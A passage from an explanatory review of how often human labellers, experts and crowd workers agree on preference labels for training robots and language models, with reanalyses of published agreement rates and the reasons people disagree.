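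Some disagreement may also arise because the script's totals are tied. *Preference Transformer* describes the rewards for the maze and the robot arm as sparse, meaning they stay at zero until the robot succeeds or comes close to the goal. If neither clip gets that far, both totals are zero and there is no higher total to prefer. Software that then picks a clip arbitrarily will contradict a person about half the time, even when one arm is plainly about to grasp the cube and the other is nowhere near it. In the flipped-robot example, the script did favour the one closer to the goal, so it may have used a more detailed reward there. The human teachers could also give a neutral answer, which the script's formula never produces. If neutral answers count as disagreements, they raise the rate further.

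The experts' own labels may also be unreliable. According to the paper, most of the collections took no more than ten minutes. Some contained 500 pairs, which leaves 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips. Either the reported time is too low or the experts often answered before the clips had finished. The non-expert contractors in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair.

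Metcalf and colleagues found scripts more satisfactory. They compared labels from a script with labels from a crowd on simulated standing, walking and running, and concluded that the script was a good proxy for people under some circumstances.

The two projects nearly allow a direct comparison of expert and crowd labels on robots. Yuan and colleagues' rules for the walking robot closely resemble those in *Preference Transformer*, and both give slipping and using only one leg as examples of abnormal walking. The projects also used some of the same public recordings. But each drew its own pairs, and the crowd's clips of the walking robots were twice as long, so the labels can't be compared pair by pair. Such a comparison would show how closely a crowd follows an expert standard on a task that requires judgement.

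### Mistakes in games

People seem to depart from the standard less often in Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that its human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of labels. A mistake here presumably means preferring the clip with the lower game score.

That is close to the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues had assumed a year earlier, but well below the 16% and 28% of scripted labels that *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* altered to imitate human mistakes. Those simulations used running, hopping and walking robots, however, and people may disagree with a hand-written reward for such robots more often than with a game score. *Preference Transformer* found high disagreement on the hopping and walking robots.

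Yuan and colleagues told their workers to prefer the clip with more points in Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, and asked them to play each game for at least ten minutes beforehand. Someone who has learned the scoring system can follow that instruction without knowing anything about strategy. An expert player might prefer a clip in which the agent scores nothing but sets up a better position, and that preference would count as an error if the labels were compared with the score.

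### Agreement within one group

Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the researchers agreed among themselves, so their 98% has no baseline. Robotics papers from 2026 give some idea of what that baseline might be.

*Eval-Actions* (2026) asked ten experts to score recordings of robots at work from 1 to 10. On average, one expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the combined ranking of the other nine. If the scores follow a bell curve and the experts are equally reliable, this roughly means that one expert would order about 87% of randomly chosen pairs of recordings the same way as the average of the other nine, and about 83% the same way as another individual expert.

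This limits how often a non-expert can agree with an expert. If every pair has a right answer and experts err independently, two experts who agree on 83% of pairs are each right about 91% of the time. Even a flawless labeller would then match a single expert on only about 91% of pairs. The crowd workers' 98% agreement on the left turn is above that limit, which is further reason to think that the driving task, with its explicit rules and filter, made agreement unusually likely.

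In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people chose the better of two robot videos in 200 pairs from a standard set of simulated tasks, and in another 200 from simulations modelled on real robots. They were unanimous on 78.5% of the first set and 80.0% of the second. Three coin-flippers would be unanimous on 25%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees, so these figures correspond to agreement between two people of about 86% and 87%. (The instructions told each annotator, "You are an expert in robotic performance comparison", but a sentence in the instructions doesn't make anyone an expert.)

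Easy pairs raise these numbers. In about a third of the pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which should make the choice easy. If all three annotators agreed on every such pair, they were unanimous on only 68% to 70% of the pairs in which both robots succeeded or both failed. That means any two annotators agreed on about 78% to 80% of those pairs, on average. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people using an ordinary interface repeated their own answers about a robot arm 79% of the time. So on pairs without an obvious winner, a non-expert who matched an expert 80% of the time would be doing about as well as one could expect.

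Human-likeness is harder to define than success, and there is less evidence on it. Yuan and colleagues showed five people three videos of a walking robot set to different levels of human-likeness. All five correctly identified the most human-like video, and one misidentified the least. Three videos are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five labellers compared clips of simulated robot hands. Most of their average preferences agreed in direction, though the labellers sometimes disagreed. Pairs of clips were drawn separately for each person, so some of the differences may come from the clips.

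Many training datasets can't be used to measure how often labellers agree. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not among the authors each compared 50 pairs of clips of a robot pressing a button and 50 pairs of a robot opening a door. The interface offered no tie, so they had to choose one clip from each pair. The pairs for each task came from 100 clips, which can form 4,950 pairs. If the software drew pairs at random, two labellers would have had an average of about half a pair in common per task. This is sensible, because a new pair usually gives the reward model more information than a second label on an old one, but it leaves almost no data for measuring disagreement between labellers.

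The table brings the figures together. Dashes mark missing numbers, and "about" marks conversions that rest on the assumptions above.

| Study | Task | Who was compared | Agreement | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, description only | Simulated car turning left | Crowd workers and researchers | — | No filter |
| The same, with worked examples | Simulated car turning left | Crowd workers and researchers | — | No filter |
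| The same, with examples and filter | Simulated car turning left | Crowd workers and researchers | 98% | — |
| *Preference Transformer* | Maze, walking and hopping robots, robot arm | Researchers and a scripted teacher | — (disagreement "quite high") | — |
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Atari games | Human labellers and, presumably, the game score | 90–95% | — |
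| *Eval-Actions* | Robot recordings, scored from 1 to 10 | Each expert and the other nine | Correlation of 0.91; about 87% of pairs | — |
| *R2S-Eval*, standard tasks | Pairs of robot videos | Three annotators | 78.5% unanimous; about 86% between two people | — |
| *R2S-Eval*, real-to-sim tasks | Pairs of robot videos | Three annotators | 80.0% unanimous; about 87% between two people | — |
| Lyu and colleagues | Robot arm moving cans | Each person with their own earlier answer | 79%, or 89% with differences highlighted | — |
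| *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* | Simulated robot hands | Five labellers, on separately drawn pairs | — | — |
| *PAWS* | Pressing a button, opening a door | Ten labellers who were not authors | — | — |

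## How often do experts and non-experts disagree about a language model's answers?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn by reinforcement learning on preference labels. Researchers have had experts and non-experts label the same pairs of written answers, which they have rarely done with clips of robots or games. A labeller can reread an answer and check its facts, so the disagreement rates may not carry over to a two-second video of a robot.

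### Researchers and paid labellers

The first projects compared paid labellers with the researchers who had set the task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to continue a text cheerfully and to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Labellers chose the best of four versions. Two of the researchers then answered 100 of the queries that five labellers had each answered. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labellers choose between two summaries of a Reddit post.

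| | Cheerful continuations, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |

In 2019 the researchers agreed with each other far more than with the labellers. The normalised kappa described earlier, which divides agreement between groups by agreement within them, is 0.87 for the cheerful continuations, so inconsistency within the groups explains most of that gap. For the summaries it is only 0.47. There the labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues name a likely candidate: the 2019 labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the post. (The researcher-labeller rates have a margin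 of 5 points either way, so the difference between 46% and 38% could still be chance.)

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking their agreement with the researchers. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other. But the 77% agreement mainly shows how well non-experts can learn the researchers' standard, as with the crowd workers who labelled left turns for Yuan and colleagues.

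The 72% in the table comes from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), which summarises the 2020 data in more detail. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, where the same model had written both summaries, to about 80% on the easiest. It rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed their choices. Politeness may explain some of that rise, but a disagreement that disappears after a conversation was probably due to an oversight rather than a difference in values.

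Agreement varied in later projects. Kaufmann and colleagues report that labellers for a 2022 project on following instructions agreed with each other 73% of the time, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers and crowd workers at Anthropic agreed poorly on average. They also cite studies of summarisation in which crowd workers' quality ratings did not correlate with experts'.

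### A trained group and the general public

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a small test by the Chinese company Baichuan AI that comes closer to comparing experts with the public. The "expert group" were highly educated in-house annotators who had gone through several rounds of specialised training, and the other group came from the general public. Both groups compared 209 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects, and said whether the first answer was better, worse or of the same quality.

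Experts and non-experts gave the same judgement on 70% of the pairs and opposite judgements on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. Most disagreements were therefore about whether one answer was better, rather than which one. Opposite judgements are worse for a reward model, because replacing a label with its opposite moves the training target twice as far as replacing it with a tie.

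Yan and colleagues report that on pairs with a winner, the two groups agreed 77% of the time and contradicted each other 6.5% of the time. These figures add up to only 83.5%, so the set must include pairs that one group called a tie. When both groups chose a winner, they chose the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of every 83.5 pairs). Agreement on the same test is therefore 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how a researcher handles ties.

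The appendix doesn't report how often people within each group agreed with each other. If two members of the trained group would also have agreed on only 70% of the pairs, the test would be no evidence that training mattered.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label 85 pairs that staff had picked with a focus on cases where the trained group and the public disagreed. GPT-4 agreed with the trained group on 64% of the pairs and with the public on 44%. Pairs on which the two groups disagree are probably harder than average, and GPT-4 could match at most one group on each of them. The 64% therefore can't be compared with the 70%, as the body of the paper does when it concludes that AI labels match experts less well than human labels do.

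A made-up example shows how much the selection of pairs can matter. The groups disagreed on about 63 of the 209 pairs and agreed on about 146. If GPT-4 matched the trained group on 55% of the disputed pairs and 85% of the others, it would match them on 76% of all pairs, more often than the public did. The true figure could also be lower than 70%, and the selected pairs aren't enough to determine it. The groups must have agreed on some of the selected pairs, because the rates of 64% and 44% add up to more than 100%. The selected pairs do suggest that GPT-4 tended to agree with the trained group when the two groups differed.

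### MultiPref

The public dataset MultiPref has far more labels and keeps each person's labels separate. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two experts compared each pair on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers identified experts by asking about education, such as whether someone had a bachelor's or graduate degree. Ties make up about 27% of the 4,847 labels that Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) took from the dataset for a test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the data in *ResponseRank*.

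*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with non-experts and found a lot of disagreement throughout. The two experts who labelled the same pair chose different labels 50.1% of the time. Given the three possible labels and how often each appears in MultiPref, they would agree on roughly 36% of pairs by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.2.

Two people often disagree, so many pairs have no majority within a group. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' label on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% the two groups preferred opposite responses.

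At first sight, this looks like a difference between experts and crowds. But people who disagree this much will often end up in opposing pairs by luck. Suppose that expertise made no difference at all. Every pair of answers has one most likely label, which each labeller gives with a probability of two-thirds, and each of the other two labels has a probability of one-sixth. The results would look much like Jha's:

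| | MultiPref | If expertise made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 49.9% | 50% |
| Experts agree with each other, and so do crowd workers | 27.6% | 25% |
| Of those pairs, the groups' labels differ | 23.6% | 20% |
| Of those pairs, the groups name opposite winners | 9.2% | up to 10% |

This is a crude model. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which could shift the expected 20% by a few points in either direction. Still, four people with the same degree might have disagreed at nearly the same rates, so these rates are weak evidence that experts and crowd workers want different things.

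Jha doesn't report how often two crowd workers agreed overall, but crowd workers agreed with each other on 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed (27.6 out of 49.9). They probably agreed less often on the other pairs, which the experts had found harder, so their overall rate is likely to be below 55% and may be close to the experts' 50%.

Zhang and colleagues give only a pooled figure, a weighted kappa of 0.27 across all four labellers. They found that labellers disagreed about the winner in about 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had a strong preference. They attribute most of these disagreements to taste and unclear requests. In 11% of all pairs, at least one labeller strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

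Estimates of how often the two groups contradict each other also depend on how a researcher treats split votes. Jha tried several rules on the full dataset, and the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Counting every split as a tie gives the lowest figure, which is the same 265 or so contradictions as the 9.2%, divided by all 10,461 pairs. Counting a split as a win for the first answer if either labeller chose it gives the highest. Under that rule, the experts and the crowd count as opposed even when one expert prefers the first answer and the other three people prefer the second.

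There are some signs of a real difference between the groups. If experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, an AI judge would agree with both equally often. Jha tested three AI judges, and each agreed more often with the crowd workers, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The crowd workers may simply have been more consistent, or they may have favoured the same features of an answer as the judges. In the Baichuan test, GPT-4 agreed more with the experts, so agreement with AI is not a reliable sign of expertise. Replacing experts with crowd workers also changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The ranking of the models stayed the same because most of the disagreements cancelled out. A reward model trains on the individual labels, not on an average over thousands of pairs, so it does not benefit from this cancelling, though Jha did not test the effect on a reward model.

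Low agreement does not mean that the labellers clicked at random. MultiPref also asked them which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. Pan and colleagues used these answers to predict each person's overall preference. They predicted a winner only when one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Predictions from a person's own answers contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. Predictions from the average of the other three labellers' answers did so in 28.8%. People were consistent with themselves, but they saw different things in the same text. (Someone who has just filled in three criteria may, of course, choose an overall winner to match.)

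The word "expert" also needs some caution here, because MultiPref recruited its labellers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, where a claim to expertise can mean little. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how accurately people could tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not and 80.8% for local students with training in the subject. The paper suggests that Prolific's description of the expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics.

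### Do experts agree with each other?

Two kinds of expert can disagree as much as experts and crowd workers do. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test questions. Its authors and the experts they recruited had judged some of the same pairs of answers. On 246 pairs where neither group was split, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The figures for experts and crowd workers in MultiPref were 23.6% and 9.2%. A study that uses its own authors as the expert standard might therefore get noticeably different results with outside specialists.

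Agreement between experts also varies by field. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. These experts agreed with each other about as often as the paid labellers of Reddit summaries did.

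The practical ceiling for any model that learns from these labels is higher than the 71.4% given in the paper. By the same reasoning as for the robot recordings, a labeller who made no mistakes would match a single expert on about 83% of pairs and the majority of three experts on about 92%.

The lowest agreement comes from a study of mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. Then each rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm, without knowing which model had written it.

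Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and they regard anything below 0.40 as poor. It was 0.27 for all the ratings together, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and from noise. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked encouraging suicide, where a bad answer could do more harm, than about answers on attention-deficit disorder. The average deviations were 0.60 and 0.46 points, respectively.

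In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical framework. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it could not. Another cared most about whether the person would stay in the conversation and seek help, so a safe but cold answer counted as a failure. The third looked for awareness of the person's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest ratings overall. All three frameworks are defensible in psychiatry, and Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

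The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about "boundaries", meaning how well an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first rated 4.

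Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters differ only in strictness. If one psychiatrist gave every answer a 4, another gave every answer a 3 and the third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two of them ranked the answers in opposite orders. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive (0.09), which suggests that the psychiatrists' ratings rose and fell together a little.

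Preference labels come from comparisons, which remove differences in strictness, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can both prefer the same answer. But comparisons would not have produced full agreement here. If the third psychiatrist had judged random pairs of answers by the same standard for boundaries, both answers would have rated a 2 in about 85% of pairs, and the natural label would have been a tie. The first psychiatrist, who used ratings from 3 to 5, would have found a winner in many of the same pairs. A study of pairwise choices by the same people would show how much of the disagreement remains, and adding a lay group would show whether psychiatrists disagree more or less than their patients would.

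Experts can agree much more on narrower questions in the same field. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support from language models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed the person and 0.69 for how much it helped them see the situation differently. Kappa was lower, at 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), for how much the answer endorsed the person's own view.

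## Why do labellers disagree?

Some disagreements would disappear if every labeller knew what the expert knows and looked as carefully. A researcher who discards the mistaken label in such a case removes only an error. Other disagreements would remain, because two people can understand a pair of clips equally well and still want different things. Discarding a label then removes a legitimate view. (Some labels are neither, since a person with no preference may still click on one of the clips.)

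### Not knowing the task

Many people misunderstand even a simple task after a lesson on it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught paid online participants a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. Players lose a point for most moves, gain a point for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. If they hit a sheep, they lose 50 points and the game ends. The participants played practice maps, compared pairs of short routes and answered questions about the rules. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the questions, or who ever preferred a route that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. They removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another.

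More knowledge would probably have prevented most of these errors. Discarding labels is a reasonable response to them, but it also removes the correct labels that the same people gave. The researchers could identify errors unusually easily because they had written the game's scoring rules, whereas no one has such rules for judging whether a backflip is graceful.

### Not noticing the difference

Someone who knows the task well can still overlook the one thing that separates two clips. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adapts the Bradley-Terry model to this problem, using an idea from economics: people ration their attention and examine some choices more closely than others. The model describes the log-odds of preferring A to B, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

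$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(R(A) - R(B))$$

R is the value a labeller would give each clip after considering everything relevant. β measures how much attention the labeller gives the pair, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the clip on the left. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets η to zero and uses the same β for every pair.

Since β and the reward gap still appear only as a product, an almost even split can arise in two ways. A pair may be "hard because close", in Xing's words, with A barely better than B, or "hard because hidden", with A much better but in a way that is hard to see. A reward model that assumes constant attention learns a tiny gap in both cases, and more labels of the same kind only measure the split more precisely. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed even to find out which clip is better.

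Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank clips in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, clips A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the attention levels for which the paper reports a reversal. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry model that best fits the labels if every pair gets the same number of labels.

| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | People who choose the better clip | Fitted model's prediction |
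|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted model ranks B above A. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 60 comparisons against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. When all pairs get equal numbers of labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks clips by their total wins, so B ranks first because labellers can easily see that it is better than C. This could happen if A and C look alike at a glance. Discarding pairs with less than 80% agreement would remove both pairs that include A, leaving no evidence that A is the best.

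Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example they add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, they accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, whereas chance alone would have produced 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single reward scale, but only weak evidence for inattention, because pooling votes from many people and many questions can create the same pattern. The analysis left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes in the original data. Counting each tie as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06).

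Better evidence that people differ in how well they notice things comes from a task with right answers. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person's β was six times the least sensitive person's. At the smallest difference in angle, the most sensitive person would be right about 94% of the time and the least sensitive about 61%. Two of these people would often have disagreed, even though their values had no bearing on the answer.

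People also took longer over closer pairs, 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Xing suggests recording response times because, unlike a single label, they give some indication of the size of the gap. But nothing about the bars was hidden. A labeller who misses a difference entirely may answer quickly, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference.

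Expertise should help when it tells labellers what to look for, but it can't supply relevant facts that the clip doesn't show, such as the torque in a robot's joints. In those cases, a different camera angle or an interface that highlights differences may help more than a better-qualified labeller. In the study of a robot arm moving cans, highlighting made each person's labels more consistent.

### Different beliefs about the agent

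Two labellers who see the same clip and want the same outcome can disagree because they expect different behaviour from the agent. Suppose one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a longer road inland. Neither falls in the clip. If the short road earns 10 more points and a fall loses 1,000, the short road is worth recommending only to an agent that would fall on fewer than 1% of trips. A labeller will prefer the cliff road if they trust the agent to fall less often than that, and the inland road otherwise.

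*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a model of preference. It replaces a clip's total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the total "advantage" of its actions, meaning how much better each action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The labeller calculates this advantage for the agent they imagine, which may differ from the real one. Under simplified conditions, including error-free labels on single actions, misjudging an action's value by δ reduces the agent's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times δ, which is high enough to permit large losses but doesn't show that they are likely.

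Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real labels in a driving simulator study with 259 people. One group first watched the car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, with one faster car and one more cautious car in each pair. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious car more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

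The effect was small. If one person from each of these two groups is picked at random, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the video made no difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The sample was also heavily filtered. After attention checks left 146 people, the researchers randomly dropped eight more to equalise the groups, and they used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, a short video changed the labels even though the clips stayed the same and, presumably, so did people's views on crashing.

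A simulation tested how a labeller's belief about the agent's randomness affects what the agent learns. A program labelled routes across a grid with a goal and a cliff, assuming that the agent would make a certain share of its moves at random. When the agent made 30% of its moves at random, labels that assumed a perfect agent led to an average return of −4.07, compared with −3.70 for labels that assumed the correct amount of randomness. At 50%, the returns were −8.45 and −7.36. The labels that assumed a perfect agent did worse in these cases because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliff. But at 10% they did better (3.11 against 1.47), so an accurate belief is not always the most useful.

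Domain expertise may not remove this kind of disagreement. A driving instructor knows what a learner can handle, but an automated car fails in different ways from a learner. The researcher who built the agent may judge its abilities more accurately than the instructor, despite knowing less about driving. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them its current behaviour. That seems better than discarding the labels of people who guessed wrong, since nobody had told them what to assume.

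### Different standards of "better"

Labellers may also reject the measure that the researcher uses as the standard. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference for ambiguous pairs. In one type of comparison illustrated in the paper, most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because motion that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons were of this type.

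These volunteers could see the score, so they can't have been ignorant of it. A filter that compared their labels with a scripted teacher's would have counted their choices as errors. Whether those choices were errors depends on what the robot is for. Someone who shares a kitchen with it may care about clumsy motion, while a factory operator may care only that the window opens.

People can also disagree with a scripted teacher even when they fully accept its reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared two ways of judging clips with the same rewards. "Partial return" is the total reward within the clip, which is what the Bradley-Terry model and most scripted teachers use. "Regret" measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. In the delivery game, a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can have a higher partial return, but also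 higher regret, than one that heads straight there. Among participants who had learned the rewards and then simply said which path they preferred, about 69% of choices matched regret and about 54% matched partial return.

The researchers tried changing how people answer instead of changing the learner to fit people. They showed people each path's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage choices based on partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage choices based on regret. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

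| What the researchers changed | Rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people in the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
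| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training people to follow partial return had a large effect, since they didn't follow it much on their own. Training them to follow regret had a smaller effect because they already tended to do so. Changing a few words in the question moved choices towards partial return by about 10 percentage points, but the wording meant to encourage regret had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two rewordings significantly increased the match with its intended rule. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each giving about 50 labels. The significance tests treated these labels as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

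In most cases, the changed labels also produced a better reward model, meaning that agents trained on it played almost perfectly more often. The exception was training labellers in partial return within the same game. Their labels fitted the rule much better than the control group's, but agents trained on them did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which can leave the reward function poorly determined even when people follow the rule.

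Teaching labellers a clear rule also seems to make them skip fewer pairs. Of 500 pairs, people trained to judge by partial return answered "can't tell" on 3, people trained to judge by regret on 9, and the control group on 27. The study can't show whether people agreed with each other more, because almost no two people in a group saw the same pair.

Labellers can follow a rule without fully accepting it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 on average, and people trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2. A researcher could therefore train a group to give consistent labels that its members partly disagree with. Such labels may still be useful, since the learner interprets them correctly.

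### What people disagree about in written answers

For language models, Zhang and colleagues tried to count how often each cause occurs. They examined pairs on which labellers diverged, which made up 39% of MultiPref and, by the same definition, 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read disputed pairs and assigned each one to one or more of ten causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
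|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
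| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved style or an unclear request. Errors, which some labellers miss and others consider minor, played a part in 14% and 24%. Expertise would help most with errors. An expert still wouldn't know how long a stranger wants an answer to be, and the psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice disagreed because they used different clinical frameworks. Detailed instructions could make labellers agree about length, but they would then be applying somebody else's preference instead of their own.

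These percentages are rough. The researchers sorted only 50 new pairs from each dataset to check their categories, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They also inferred the causes from the text, so a labeller who seems to have preferred a shorter answer may instead have disliked a mistake in the longer one.

Standard reward models don't represent these disagreements well. Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of training Bradley-Terry models on the majority's choice for each pair, which erases any split before training begins. On new MultiPref pairs where people agreed on a winner, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. The average was about the same on pairs where people disagreed. Training on every individual label lowered these probabilities overall (to 67% on the agreed pairs)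 but still didn't separate the disputed pairs from the agreed ones. An agent trained on such scores gets as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for doing something everyone prefers.

The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training them to do this requires the disputed labels, but the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored those pairs with the help of the dataset's creators. If the causes in the table also apply to them, much of the disagreement left out of the release came from differences in taste rather than labelling errors.

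### Whose answer is the standard?

Calling a label an error assumes that somebody else's answer is right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three views of the labeller's role. On the "extension" view, labellers apply the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time for. On the "evidence" view, they help the designer learn a fact or what a community thinks. On the "authority" view, they have a right to decide because they represent the people affected.

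Projects differ in which view they reflect. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" with InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, and they favoured labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, which is closer to the evidence view. A method called jury learning lets the user choose which groups of people should decide and in what proportions. This reflects the authority view. The crowd workers who labelled left turns for Yuan and colleagues fit the extension view because they had to match the researchers' answers.

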